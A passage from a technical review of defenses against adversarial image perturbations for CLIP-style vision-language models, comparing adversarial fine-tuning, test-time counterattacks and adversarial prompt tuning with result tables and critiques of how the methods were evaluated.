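With the standard image encoder, accuracy under the image attack stayed at zero even after retraining the text encoder with LEAF, a much larger change than switching templates. This is expected, because LEAF trains the encoder to keep sentence vectors close to the originals, which leaves the classifier's weights largely unchanged. With a robust image encoder, the retrained text encoder lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6 points.

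Each encoder in the last row was trained to resist changes to its own kind of input. An attacker who alters both an image and a text could choose changes that reinforce each other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that such joint attacks might succeed, but did not test them.

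## Defenses that change the image side and keep the wording fixed

Researchers can keep every class sentence unchanged and retrain only the image encoder. Accuracy under attack then rises from almost zero to at least a quarter of test images, and sometimes more than half, depending on the encoder, the datasets and how much the attacker may change the pixels. No change of template raises accuracy nearly as much, so the weakness must lie mainly in how the image encoder reacts to small pixel changes. Retraining usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

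### Training on attacked images

The first such method for CLIP was TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It works as follows:

1. Encode a template sentence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and store the vectors.
2. Take a batch of labelled ImageNet photos and run PGD on each one, raising the cross-entropy loss computed with those sentences.
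3. Classify the attacked photos with the same sentences and compute the loss again.
4. Adjust the image encoder's weights to lower that loss, leave the text encoder alone, and go back to the second step with new photos.

The attack has to run afresh on every batch because the encoder keeps changing. In symbols, training looks for the encoder weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)$$

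where $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value and $p_\theta$ is the usual softmax over the class sentences.

Ordinary adversarial training would attach a new output layer for the 1,000 classes and ignore the text. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this breaks the match between images and sentences, and without it CLIP can't classify anything outside the training classes. TeCoA preserves some of that match by using the sentences as targets.

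Mao and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points over standard CLIP under attack, across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to its input. Visual prompt tuning worked better than changing the weights only when the training didn't use sentences as targets.

### Training with no text at all

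Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, object that TeCoA protects only the vectors of 1,000 ImageNet sentences. Training can distort the image vectors in any way that keeps those classes apart, even if the distortion ruins the comparison with other sentences. Their own method, FARE, needs neither sentences nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original image encoder and minimizes

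$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f_\theta(x + \delta) - f_0(x) \rVert^2$$

over many images $x$. The attacker pushes the image vector as far as possible from where the original encoder put the unaltered image, and training pulls it back.

This protects classes not named in training, because the change in cosine is bounded for every class name and template. If all vectors have length 1 and the image vector moves by a distance $d$, its cosine with any sentence vector changes by at most $d$. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound for vectors of any length.

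The comparison used the same encoder, ViT-L/14, for both methods, after two epochs of training on ImageNet. The classifier averaged a set of hand-written templates for each class. The attack used the two PGD versions from AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in training.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 |
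|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The first row confirms that an ensemble of templates doesn't protect a standard encoder.

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy on unseen datasets by 13 to 19 points, and FARE lowers it by 6 to 12. The losses vary widely between datasets. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 77.9% to 37.9%, while on the everyday objects of STL-10 it fell from 99.3% to 93.4%.

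Neither FARE nor TeCoA is always more accurate under attack. With training at 2/255, FARE is 6.5 points worse against the stronger attack. With training at 4/255, it is 3.6 points better against the weaker one, but mostly because it classifies more images correctly without an attack. About 75% of its correct answers stay correct under attack, compared with 78% for TeCoA. FARE's half-point lead in the last column depends on one dataset, PCAM, which has tissue images in two classes. FARE scored 50% on PCAM with and without an attack, as a classifier would if it gave nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average 31%.

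### The template as a training target

FARE, which fine-tunes the encoder without any text, is about as robust on unseen datasets as TeCoA, which trains against the template, so the template isn't what makes TeCoA robust. The template mainly affects which classes benefit. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA uses, TeCoA's clean accuracy rose above that of standard CLIP, and its accuracy at 2/255 was 60.6%, compared with 52.4% for FARE. On other datasets, TeCoA did worse on clean images. Class vectors are also difficult training targets because they lie so close together, as Li and colleagues found.

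In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) measured how much the template narrows the training attack. They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet photos and measured each photo's cosine similarity to the template sentence and to a detailed caption. An attack on the template sentence, as used in TeCoA, lowered the similarity to that sentence from 0.285 to 0.120, but the similarity to the caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attack, which uses no text, lowered them to 0.170 and 0.157. TeCoA therefore gives an encoder less training against changes to image content that the template doesn't mention.

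### Captions in place of class labels

Waseda and colleagues wanted to keep a text target without this narrowness. Their method, QT-AFT, uses a language model that accepts images to describe each ImageNet photo in about 50 words, close to the limit of CLIP's text encoder. Training then combines FARE's loss with a contrastive loss that trains the image encoder to match each attacked photo to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The attack is designed to raise both losses.

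They trained ViT-B/16 at 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget. The table gives averages over 16 unseen datasets.

| Training target | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences (TeCoA) | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| Original image vectors (FARE) | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Original vectors and template sentences | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Original vectors and captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| The same, with only the captions' nouns | 51.1% | 25.6% |
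| The same, without adjectives and adverbs | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| The same, with the captions' words shuffled | 49.9% | 24.0% |

With everything else unchanged, captions scored 2.5 points higher than template sentences under attack. A bare list of nouns did almost as well as captions, so most of the benefit seems to come from naming more of the things in the picture.

Waseda and colleagues conclude that adjectives and adverbs matter because removing them lowered the score by 1.5 points. But the list of nouns, which also lacks them, lost only 0.2 points, so differences of about a point may be chance variation between training runs. Some individual results look even less reliable. On textures, removing the nouns raised accuracy under attack from 14.6% to 20.8%, which would make sense for classes named with adjectives such as "striped". But all the texture scores for these altered captions are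 multiples of 1/96, so the test probably used 96 images, and the gain would amount to six of them.

With the larger ViT-L/14, training with captions raised clean accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 54.5% for FARE and 46.2% for TeCoA, but accuracy under attack was 24.7%, slightly lower than with either. This is again due to PCAM, as the encoder trained with captions leads FARE by 0.8 points on the other 11 datasets.

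### Guidance from the original model

Several other methods start from TeCoA and add a penalty for moving away from the original CLIP. PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), trains the encoder so that the class probabilities for an attacked image are close to those of the original model.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, explain how comparing probabilities differs from comparing vectors, as FARE does. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the new encoder's vector for the attacked image and the original encoder's vector for the clean one. The margin between two sentences with vectors $s_i$ and $s_j$ changes by $(s_i - s_j) \cdot \Delta r$. FARE's penalty is the squared length of $\Delta r$, so it treats all directions alike, including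 those that no class sentence depends on. For small changes, comparing probabilities penalizes movement along $s_i - s_j$ in proportion to $p_i p_j$, the product of the two classes' original probabilities. This penalty concentrates on directions that affect the classification, but it nearly vanishes when the original model was confident. With probabilities of 98% and 2%, the product is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an even split.

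Their method, TRAG, gets its directions from the text encoder:

1. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, calculate how the sentence vector would respond to small changes in the vectors of its words.
2. Record the directions in which the sentence vector moves and how far it moves in each.
3. For each training image, average these records over the classes, weighted by the original CLIP's probabilities for the clean image.
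4. Penalize $\Delta r$ more heavily along the directions with large responses, and add this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

Small changes to the words are meant to stand in for classes not named in training. The first two steps take about six minutes and only need to be done once.

Cui and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on ViT-B/32. They trained and attacked at 2/255 and used the two PGD versions from AutoAttack with 20 steps each. Their published averages include ImageNet, the training set, but the averages below cover only the other 15 datasets. AGFT, an earlier method from the same group, trains toward the original model's softened probabilities instead of the labels.

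| Method | Clean | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 65.9% | – | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 48.8% | 17.1 points | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 12.2 points | 32.0% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 8.7 points | 29.7% |
| QT-AFT (captions) | 56.1% | 9.7 points | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 56.1% | 9.7 points | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 58.8% | 7.0 points | 34.7% |

TRAG leads on both measures, but by less than its published averages suggest. Without ImageNet, its lead over AGFT under attack falls from 1.5 points to 1.0. The method that uses captions leads FARE by only half a point, a smaller gain here than in the paper that proposed it.

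The text encoder's responses also contribute little to TRAG's accuracy. When Cui and colleagues trained the same way but with a plain penalty on the length of $\Delta r$, accuracy over all 16 datasets was 58.7% clean and 34.4% under attack, compared with 59.6% and 35.1% for TRAG. Assigning each class another class's directions gave 58.8% and 34.8%. TRAG beats FARE mainly because it combines a penalty like FARE's with TeCoA's labelled training.

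All these methods lose more clean accuracy as the training budget grows. Over the 16 datasets, TRAG's clean accuracy fell from 63.7% with training at 1/255 to 54.6% at 4/255, and TeCoA's fell from 56.3% to 37.5%. A user who expects few attacks would lose a lot of accuracy by choosing the larger budget.

### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet uses about a million photos from 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP's original training used 400 million. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that the narrow data caused much of the damage on other datasets. They trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the beginning, using a billion-image web collection with both original and machine-written captions. They had first trained the text encoder on unaltered images and frozen it, so here too the adversarial training changed only the image side.

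To save computation, most of the training used small images and few attack steps. The first stage covered 5.1 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two steps of PGD per image. Two shorter stages raised the resolution to 336 by 336 pixels and the number of steps to four, and the last stage doubled the perturbation limit to 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

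The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's encoder and with TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, which is also the attack budget. The averages for nine other datasets, including pets, cars and textures, come from the individual results.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
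| TeCoA ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On Stanford Cars, ΔCLIP kept 88.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. All four encoders used standard hand-written templates, so a classifier that uses these templates can be robust if its image encoder is robust.

ΔCLIP seems to lose almost no clean accuracy, but the comparison favors it because its encoder is larger than the others and its training data differ from OpenAI's. A fairer comparison would use the same encoder trained on the same data without attacks, which might well have scored higher than ΔCLIP on clean images. ΔCLIP also has weaknesses. On EuroSAT, it scored 37.8% on clean images, against 61.4% for OpenAI's encoder, and 5.0% under attack, which is below chance. These results make it plausible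 that varied training data helps, but they don't separate its effect from those of a larger model and much longer adversarial training.

### Repairing the image before classifying it

A user who can't retrain the encoder can try to undo the attack on each image as it arrives. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) does this with test-time counterattacks (TTC), which leave the encoder and the template "a photo of a {class}" unchanged.

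TTC relies on an odd property of attacked images. When Xing and colleagues added a little random noise to an image, its vector moved less if the image had been through PGD than if it was clean. They call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region from which small random steps don't free it. The defense uses it as a warning sign:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far its vector moves, relative to the vector's length.
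2. If it moves by at least 20%, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, run two steps of PGD that push the vector as far as possible from its current position, with no pixel changing by more than 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, giving the later ones more weight, and classify the result.

The counterattack uses no text because the defender doesn't know the true class. It works if moving away from the attacked position in most directions makes a correct classification more likely.

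Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, replace the noise test with a detector built into the encoder. In a backdoor attack, someone alters a model so that a secret trigger produces an output of the attacker's choice. Their defense, BaP, plants a backdoor that adversarial perturbations themselves trigger:

1. Record the activity of one layer in the middle of the image encoder for 1,000 clean ImageNet photos and for attacked copies of them.
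2. Find the directions in which clean photos hardly vary, and within these, the average shift that the attack causes. This is the trigger.
3. Edit the layer's weights so that activity along the trigger produces a strong signal in another direction that clean photos hardly use.
4. For each new image, read the strength of that signal. If it is below a fixed threshold, classify the image as usual.
5. If it is above, change the pixels by up to 4/255, with two steps that push the image vector away from its current position and one that pulls the layer's activity toward the pattern of clean photos.

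The edit takes a few milliseconds and needs no training. Clean images take 3.75 milliseconds each, barely more than with plain CLIP, and flagged images take 57 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues compared BaP with TTC and two older defenses on ViT-B/16, always with the template "a photo of {}". One older defense ensembles altered copies of the image, a method Zhu and colleagues also tested. The other, anti-adversary, shifts the image toward the class sentence that already matches it best. The first two columns are averages over 16 datasets, with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. The last column covers the six general-object datasets, under a stronger attack from AutoAttack at 4/255.

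| Defense | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 (six datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered copies | 63.2% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Anti-adversary | 61.2% | 34.4% | 2.7% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 35.3% |

In this rerun, TTC lowered accuracy on clean images by 8.6 points on average and by 23 on ImageNet, although Xing and colleagues describe the effect as barely noticeable. On the smaller ViT-B/32, the average loss was about three points, so the fixed 20% threshold may not suit every encoder. BaP lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Most of BaP's benefit comes from the steps that push the vector away, which resemble TTC's counterattack. Without them, its accuracy under PGD was 22.3%.

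### Attackers who know the defense

Unlike a fine-tuned encoder, TTC and BaP change the image after the attacker has altered it, so testing them properly takes an adaptive attack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for the purpose have defeated test-time defenses for other models. They focus on attackers who maximize CLIP's own loss, which doesn't show how TTC would perform against an attacker who accounts for the counterattack. In the rerun, strengthening the attack alone brought TTC's accuracy close to zero.

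BaP's results on FGVC Aircraft suggest that its main test was too easy. BaP classified 22.4% of the attacked images correctly but only 20.7% of the clean ones, and a worst-case attack would never raise accuracy. One possible explanation is that the perturbation carries information about the true class, because the attacker used the label to compute it, and that BaP recovers some of this information when it pushes the image away from the attacked position.

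Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker uses the gradients of the edited encoder and also tries to keep the detector's signal below the threshold. On ImageNet at 1/255, the attack lowered BaP's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack does not account for the repair step. An attacker who also simulated that step, by computing gradients through its three pixel updates, might lower the accuracy further.

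## Defenses that replace the template with a learned prompt

Text-side defenses train a prompt on attacked images and leave both encoders unchanged. With a robust encoder, a prompt trained on labelled images from the task can more than double accuracy under attack. Published results for standard encoders conflict, and the largest gains come from tests in which the attacker didn't know the learned prompt.

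### Training a prompt against an attacker

Li and colleagues call their method adversarial prompt tuning (APT). Like CoOp, it replaces the words of the template with trained vectors $v$, but it trains them on attacked images instead of clean ones:

$$\min_{v} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p_v(y \mid x + \delta)$$

Here $p_v$ is the usual softmax over the class sentences that begin with $v$. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the perturbation δ, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing the prompt. TeCoA's training has the same form, but there the defender adjusts the weights of the image encoder. APT works as follows:

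1. Put the current vectors in front of each class name and encode the results.
2. Run three steps of PGD on each training image, raising the loss computed with these sentences.
3. Classify the attacked images with the same sentences and compute the loss again.
4. Pass the gradient back through the text encoder to the trained vectors, move them a small step to lower the loss, and return to the first step with new images.

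In one version of the learned prompt, all classes share 16 vectors, as in CoOp. In the other, each class has its own 16. That version has more than eight million learned numbers on ImageNet and can't be used for classes it wasn't trained on. The vectors don't correspond to readable text. For textures, the words closest to them include "washingtondc" and "popefrancis".

APT's training searches for class vectors that differ in directions where changing the pixels affects the encoder's output less.

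### Gains on a robust encoder

Li and colleagues tested APT on ViT-B/32 encoders from TeCoA, using 11 datasets and 100 steps of PGD against the learned prompt itself. The hand-written templates averaged 33.0% accuracy on clean images and 10.3% under attack at 4/255. The table compares two versions of APT to a linear layer that they trained on attacked images, using the same frozen encoder and no text. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

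| Labelled images per class | APT, shared prompt | APT, one prompt per class | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% / 11.4% | 28.1% / 8.1% | 19.2% / 8.5% |
| 4 | 41.8% / 15.2% | 41.9% / 14.4% | 32.4% / 13.9% |
| 16 | 51.1% / 20.2% | 54.2% / 20.7% | 51.5% / 22.9% |
| All (100 for ImageNet) | 54.9% / 24.8% | 59.4% / 27.0% | 54.9% / 27.5% |

The best APT version improved accuracy over the template by 26.4 points on clean images and 16.7 points under attack. The attack left 31% of correct answers intact with the template and 45% with the learned prompt. If that share had stayed at 31%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised accuracy under attack to about 18.5%. About half of the gain under attack comes from better classification and half from greater resistance to the attack. Rewording the template by hand had hardly changed that resistance.

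Even one shared vector helped, reaching 43.6% accuracy on clean images and 16.8% under attack with 16 images per class. The gains were small on ImageNet, where training on 16 images per class added 1.1 points on clean images and 1.9 under attack. Li and colleagues point out that TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to the template on the whole ImageNet training set, which left little for a new prompt to improve.

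The gains were smaller under AutoAttack but did not disappear. Accuracy was 8.55% with the template, 19.69% with the shared prompt and 22.47% with the class-specific prompts. The attacks used the learned prompts, so they were adaptive in the most important respect. A text prompt also adds no randomness or image processing that could hide the gradient.

### Attacks have to follow the prompt

APT's second step recomputes the perturbations as the prompt changes. Li and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which attacks the training images through the fixed template "a photo of a {class}". Since neither the encoder nor the template changes, the perturbations can be computed once and reused. With 16 images per class, the resulting shared prompt had 12.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 20.2% when the perturbations were recomputed and 10.3% for the template.

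Learning a prompt changes the classifier's class vectors, so images altered to fool the original template are no longer the worst case. Training on those images makes the prompt robust to one fixed set of distortions, but the attacker can then compute new ones. Perturbing the prompt's vectors as well as the images during training brought almost no further benefit.

APT is also more robust to fresh attacks than ordinary prompt learning. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained shared prompts on clean images, and they report the difference for each dataset. On average, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 6.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. The ordinary prompt must therefore have scored about 55% on clean images and 13% under attack, so only about a quarter of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, a smaller share than with the template.

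### Moving the prompt to other datasets

Li and colleagues tested a learned prompt without labels from the new task by training one shared vector on 100 images per ImageNet class and using it on the other ten datasets. Average accuracy under attack was 12.1%, up from 10.4% with a single general template. Clean accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.5%, about the same as the 32.3% that dataset-specific templates achieve without training.

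Oxford Pets accounts for about two fifths of the gain under attack. Accuracy there rose from 14.6% to 21.9%, while the other nine datasets gained an average of 1.1 points. The prompt may have transferred so well to pets because ImageNet contains many dog breeds. Clean accuracy on flowers fell by 2.3 points.

The results on shifted versions of ImageNet were similar. A shared prompt trained on 16 images per class raised accuracy under attack from 7.5% to 9.0% on ImageNet-V2 and from 7.2% to 8.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Class-specific prompts did worse than the template on both datasets and on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Most of APT's large gains thus depend on labelled images from the dataset it is tested on.

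### AdvPT's gains on a standard encoder

Li and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that APT failed to improve on the template or collapsed during training when used with a standard image encoder. But Zhang and colleagues report gains with a standard encoder for their own method, AdvPT, which trains 32 shared vectors. On ImageNet with a standard ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised accuracy under PGD from 6.6% to 19.9%. Over eight datasets, average accuracy under PGD rose from 13.6% to 37.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 66.8% to 77.0%.

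AdvPT attacks each training image once, stores the attacked image's vector, and then discards the image encoder. It trains the prompt to classify the stored vectors correctly. This takes far less time than conventional adversarial training, but the perturbations stay fixed while the prompt changes.

| | APT | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Robust | Standard |
| Training attack | Recomputed against the current prompt | Computed once, without any text |
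| Perturbation budget in the main test | 1/255 or 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Goal of the main test attack | Make the learned prompt give a wrong answer | Move the image vector away from its original position |
| Does the attacker know the learned prompt? | Yes | No |

The attack used to test AdvPT was weak, despite its large budget of 16/255. Under it, the untuned template kept 24.4% accuracy on Oxford Pets with ViT-B/16 and 50.3% with ViT-L/14. In the tests of closed-loop bidirectional prompting, a defense published in 2026, a standard encoder with a template kept about 1% on the same dataset at only 1/255, so a good attack at 16/255 would have left even less.

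Much of this is probably because the attack increases the distance between the old and new image vectors without considering which class is closest. The vector can therefore move a long way and still be nearest the correct class sentence. A text-based attack moves it directly across the boundary between classes. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a loss that uses the class sentences, the template's accuracy fell to 0.0%.

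AdvPT kept between about 3% and 30% in that test, depending on the dataset and encoder. But Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the prompt tuning, so AdvPT presumably faced an attack designed, like the one on the template, using the template's sentences instead of the learned prompt. That can matter a great deal, since keeping APT's learned prompt secret raised its accuracy under attack by more than ten points.

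Two more of AdvPT's comparisons suggest that its gains depend on the choice of attack. Randomly rescaling the attacked images, without a learned prompt, raised the template's average accuracy from 13.6% to 58.8%, well above AdvPT's 37.0%. This attack is a poor test of worst-case robustness, since such a simple step can disrupt it. When Zhang and colleagues transferred perturbations from a different network, a ResNet-50, AdvPT raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 59.6%, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack hardly changed, at 75% with the template and 77% with AdvPT.

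### The linear-probe control

Unlike the template, AdvPT learns from labelled images, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the labels alone could explain the gain. They trained a linear probe on clean images from seven of the datasets. With ViT-B/16, the probe averaged 86.9% accuracy on clean images. Under PGD it averaged 7.5%, compared with 14.6% for the template and 39.4% for AdvPT.

The control shows that neither training on labelled images nor higher clean accuracy is enough to make a classifier robust to this attack. It doesn't show that the gain requires a text prompt, because the probe was not trained on attacked images. A better control would train the linear layer on AdvPT's stored vectors of attacked images. If that layer did as well as AdvPT, the benefit would come from fitting a classifier to one kind of distortion, much as PromptSmooth's prompts adapted to random noise.

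### Attackers who know the learned prompt

Two later papers come closer to settling the dispute. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests AdvPT in APT's setting, with a robust encoder, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and attacks that use the learned prompt. The averages cover 11 datasets, and both methods learned their prompts from all the training data.

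| Text | Clean | PGD | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 33.1% | 10.4% | 31% |
| AdvPT | 58.8% | 15.3% | 26% |
| APT, shared prompt | 54.9% | 23.7% | 43% |

AdvPT was more accurate than the template under attack only because it classified far more clean images correctly. On ImageNet, where its clean accuracy rose by less than five points, its accuracy under attack was 9.1%, lower than the template's 10.3%. With 16 images per class, AdvPT averaged 53.0% on clean images and 13.1% under attack, close to the 55% and 13% that Li and colleagues' experiments imply for a prompt trained on clean images. AdvPT's training on stored perturbations seems to have added little or no resistance once the attacker used the learned prompt.

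In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a standard ViT-B/32 against 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, and the attacks again used the learned prompt. They trained prompts for the text encoder, the image encoder or both, using 16 labelled images per class. An image prompt here is mostly a set of trained vectors that the image encoder processes along with the image patches.

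| Trained prompts | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written template) | 61.9% | 4.3% |
| Text only | 60.7% | 6.4% |
| Image only | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Text and image | 58.6% | 30.8% |
| Text and image, with the paper's own loss (FAP) | 65.3% | 34.6% |

A text prompt on a standard encoder gained 2.1 points at one sixteenth of AdvPT's budget. The gain was 7.2 points on flowers and 5.4 on textures, but only 0.5 on ImageNet, and accuracy on food fell. Li and colleagues found no improvement, which may slightly understate the benefit at the smallest budgets.

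A large gain from learned prompts is also doubtful for a geometric reason. A linear layer can represent every classifier that a text prompt can produce, and others that no text would produce. Li and colleagues say that adversarially trained linear layers also failed to make a standard encoder robust. If training can't find a robust classifier when the class vectors are unconstrained, it is unlikely to find one when they must come from a text prompt.

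The evidence suggests that AdvPT's large gains come from the weak attack used to test it. Zhao and colleagues used a robust encoder, and Zhou and colleagues trained their text prompts differently, so neither later paper repeats the disputed experiment exactly. A decisive test would run PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255 on a standard ViT-B/16 with AdvPT's finished prompts, using those same prompts to compute the attack's loss. If the weak attack explains the gains, accuracy should fall to a few percent. If accuracy stayed near 37%, a problem in Li and colleagues' training would be the more likely explanation.

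### Prompts for the image encoder

FAP's 34.6% shows that a small number of trained vectors can make a standard encoder much more robust, as long as some of them go into the image encoder. Those vectors change how the encoder responds to pixels, which a text prompt can't do. FAP inserts vectors into the first nine layers of both encoders and computes the text vectors from the image ones, so it is as much an image-side defense as a text-prompt defense.

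Comparing image prompts alone with image and text prompts together probably overstates how much the text prompts help, because training with image prompts alone failed completely on some datasets. Clean accuracy was about 1% on the food and human action datasets.

FAP's loss has a part for clean images and a part for attacked ones:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \, (1 + \cos(z, z')) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

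Here $x'$ is the attacked image, and $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors of the clean and attacked images. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the last factor is small when the attack doesn't change the prediction. The factor with the cosine rewards keeping the two image vectors apart. Zhou and colleagues argue that this factor, though it seems to work against robustness, prevents a shortcut in training where the attacks become too small for the model to learn from.

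The learned prompts work much better on the classes they were trained on than on new ones. In the base-to-new test, FAP scored 70.5% on clean images and 38.1% under attack on the training classes, but 49.6% and 21.9% on new classes. On flowers, accuracy under attack fell from 65.5% on the training classes to 18.1% on new ones. The standard encoder with the template scores 61.9% on clean images even when choosing among all the classes at once, so FAP's robustness probably comes with a large loss of clean accuracy on new classes.

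Attack strength matters here too. Zhou and colleagues trained FAP on ImageNet and tested it on the ten other datasets at 1/255. Its accuracy averaged about 25% under PGD, but 17.8% under the two PGD versions from AutoAttack.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, blame overfitting on training that considers only attacked images and their labels. Their method, CAPT, also trains prompts for both encoders. It penalizes different predictions on clean and attacked images, and adds a second penalty that uses the frozen original CLIP as a guide. During training, CAPT adjusts the balance between learning from the original model and relying on the tuned one.

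### Mixtures of learned prompts

Zhao and colleagues propose another remedy for overfitting, which they call AMPT. It changes only the text side:

1. Train eight prompts of 16 vectors each, or three on the datasets where eight would take too much computation.
2. Encode the class names with every prompt.
3. Give the image vector to a small network, called a router, which assigns a weight to each prompt.
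4. Average each class's sentence vectors with these weights and classify the image.

The training attack and, by default, the test attack use the gradients of the whole procedure, including the router. With all the training data and shared prompts, AMPT reached 25.9% under PGD and 21.2% under AutoAttack. APT reached 23.7% under PGD in the same comparison and 19.7% under AutoAttack in its own paper.

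Most of AMPT's benefit seems to come from averaging, as with hand-written templates. On Caltech101, one prompt had 56.8% accuracy under attack, an equally weighted mixture had 59.2%, and a mixture weighted by the router had 60.1%. Adding prompts also worked better than lengthening one. Across five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors beat one of 64 by 4.3 points under attack, although both had the same number of trained values. With class-specific prompts, however, AMPT's lead over APT under PGD was only 0.3 points.

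AMPT transfers better than APT but still poorly. Zhao and colleagues trained both on Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets. APT averaged 14.8% accuracy on clean images and 3.4% under attack, while AMPT averaged 18.4% and 4.9%. In their results, the hand-written templates averaged 27.4% and 6.7% on the same datasets, so a user with no labels for the new task would be better off keeping the template. Caltech101 has only about 100 classes, though, and APT's prompt trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes slightly beat the template on other datasets.

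### Prompts that adapt to each test image

Test-time methods adjust the prompt for each image as it arrives, without using its label, to avoid overfitting. TAPT, a 2025 method, makes several altered copies of the image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the prompt to make the average prediction for the copies more confident and to bring the mean and variance of the image encoder's layer activations closer to values recorded in advance on clean and attacked ImageNet images. A related method, R-TPT, lowers the uncertainty of each copy's prediction separately and then combines the copies according to how reliable they seem.

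*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends TAPT by replacing its single prompt with several, which a router combines for each image. A penalty keeps the prompts different from one another and stops the router from relying on only a few. TAME starts from prompts trained adversarially on ImageNet, so it uses labelled images, but none from the new task. All its main versions place prompts in the image encoder, and some also place them in the text encoder. The paper reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 54.1% with ViT-B/16 and 49.1% with ViT-B/32.

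These figures are hard to compare with APT's because the defense adjusts its prompts during inference, after the attacker has altered the image. Wang and colleagues do give the attacker full knowledge of the model's weights. But as with the test-time counterattacks on the image side, a proper test needs an attacker who computes gradients through the whole defense, including the altered copies and the prompt adjustment, rather than one who runs AutoAttack on the model before the adjustment.

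### Fair comparisons for methods that use labels

The template is a useful baseline for measuring the total benefit of a defense, but comparing it with a prompt trained on labelled images of the same task isn't fair. With 16 images per class on the robust encoder, accuracy under attack at 4/255 is 10.3% for the template, about 13% for a prompt trained on clean images, 20.2% for APT's shared prompt and 22.9% for the adversarially trained linear layer. A comparison with the template alone would show APT's gain, but not that a classifier without text can exceed it.

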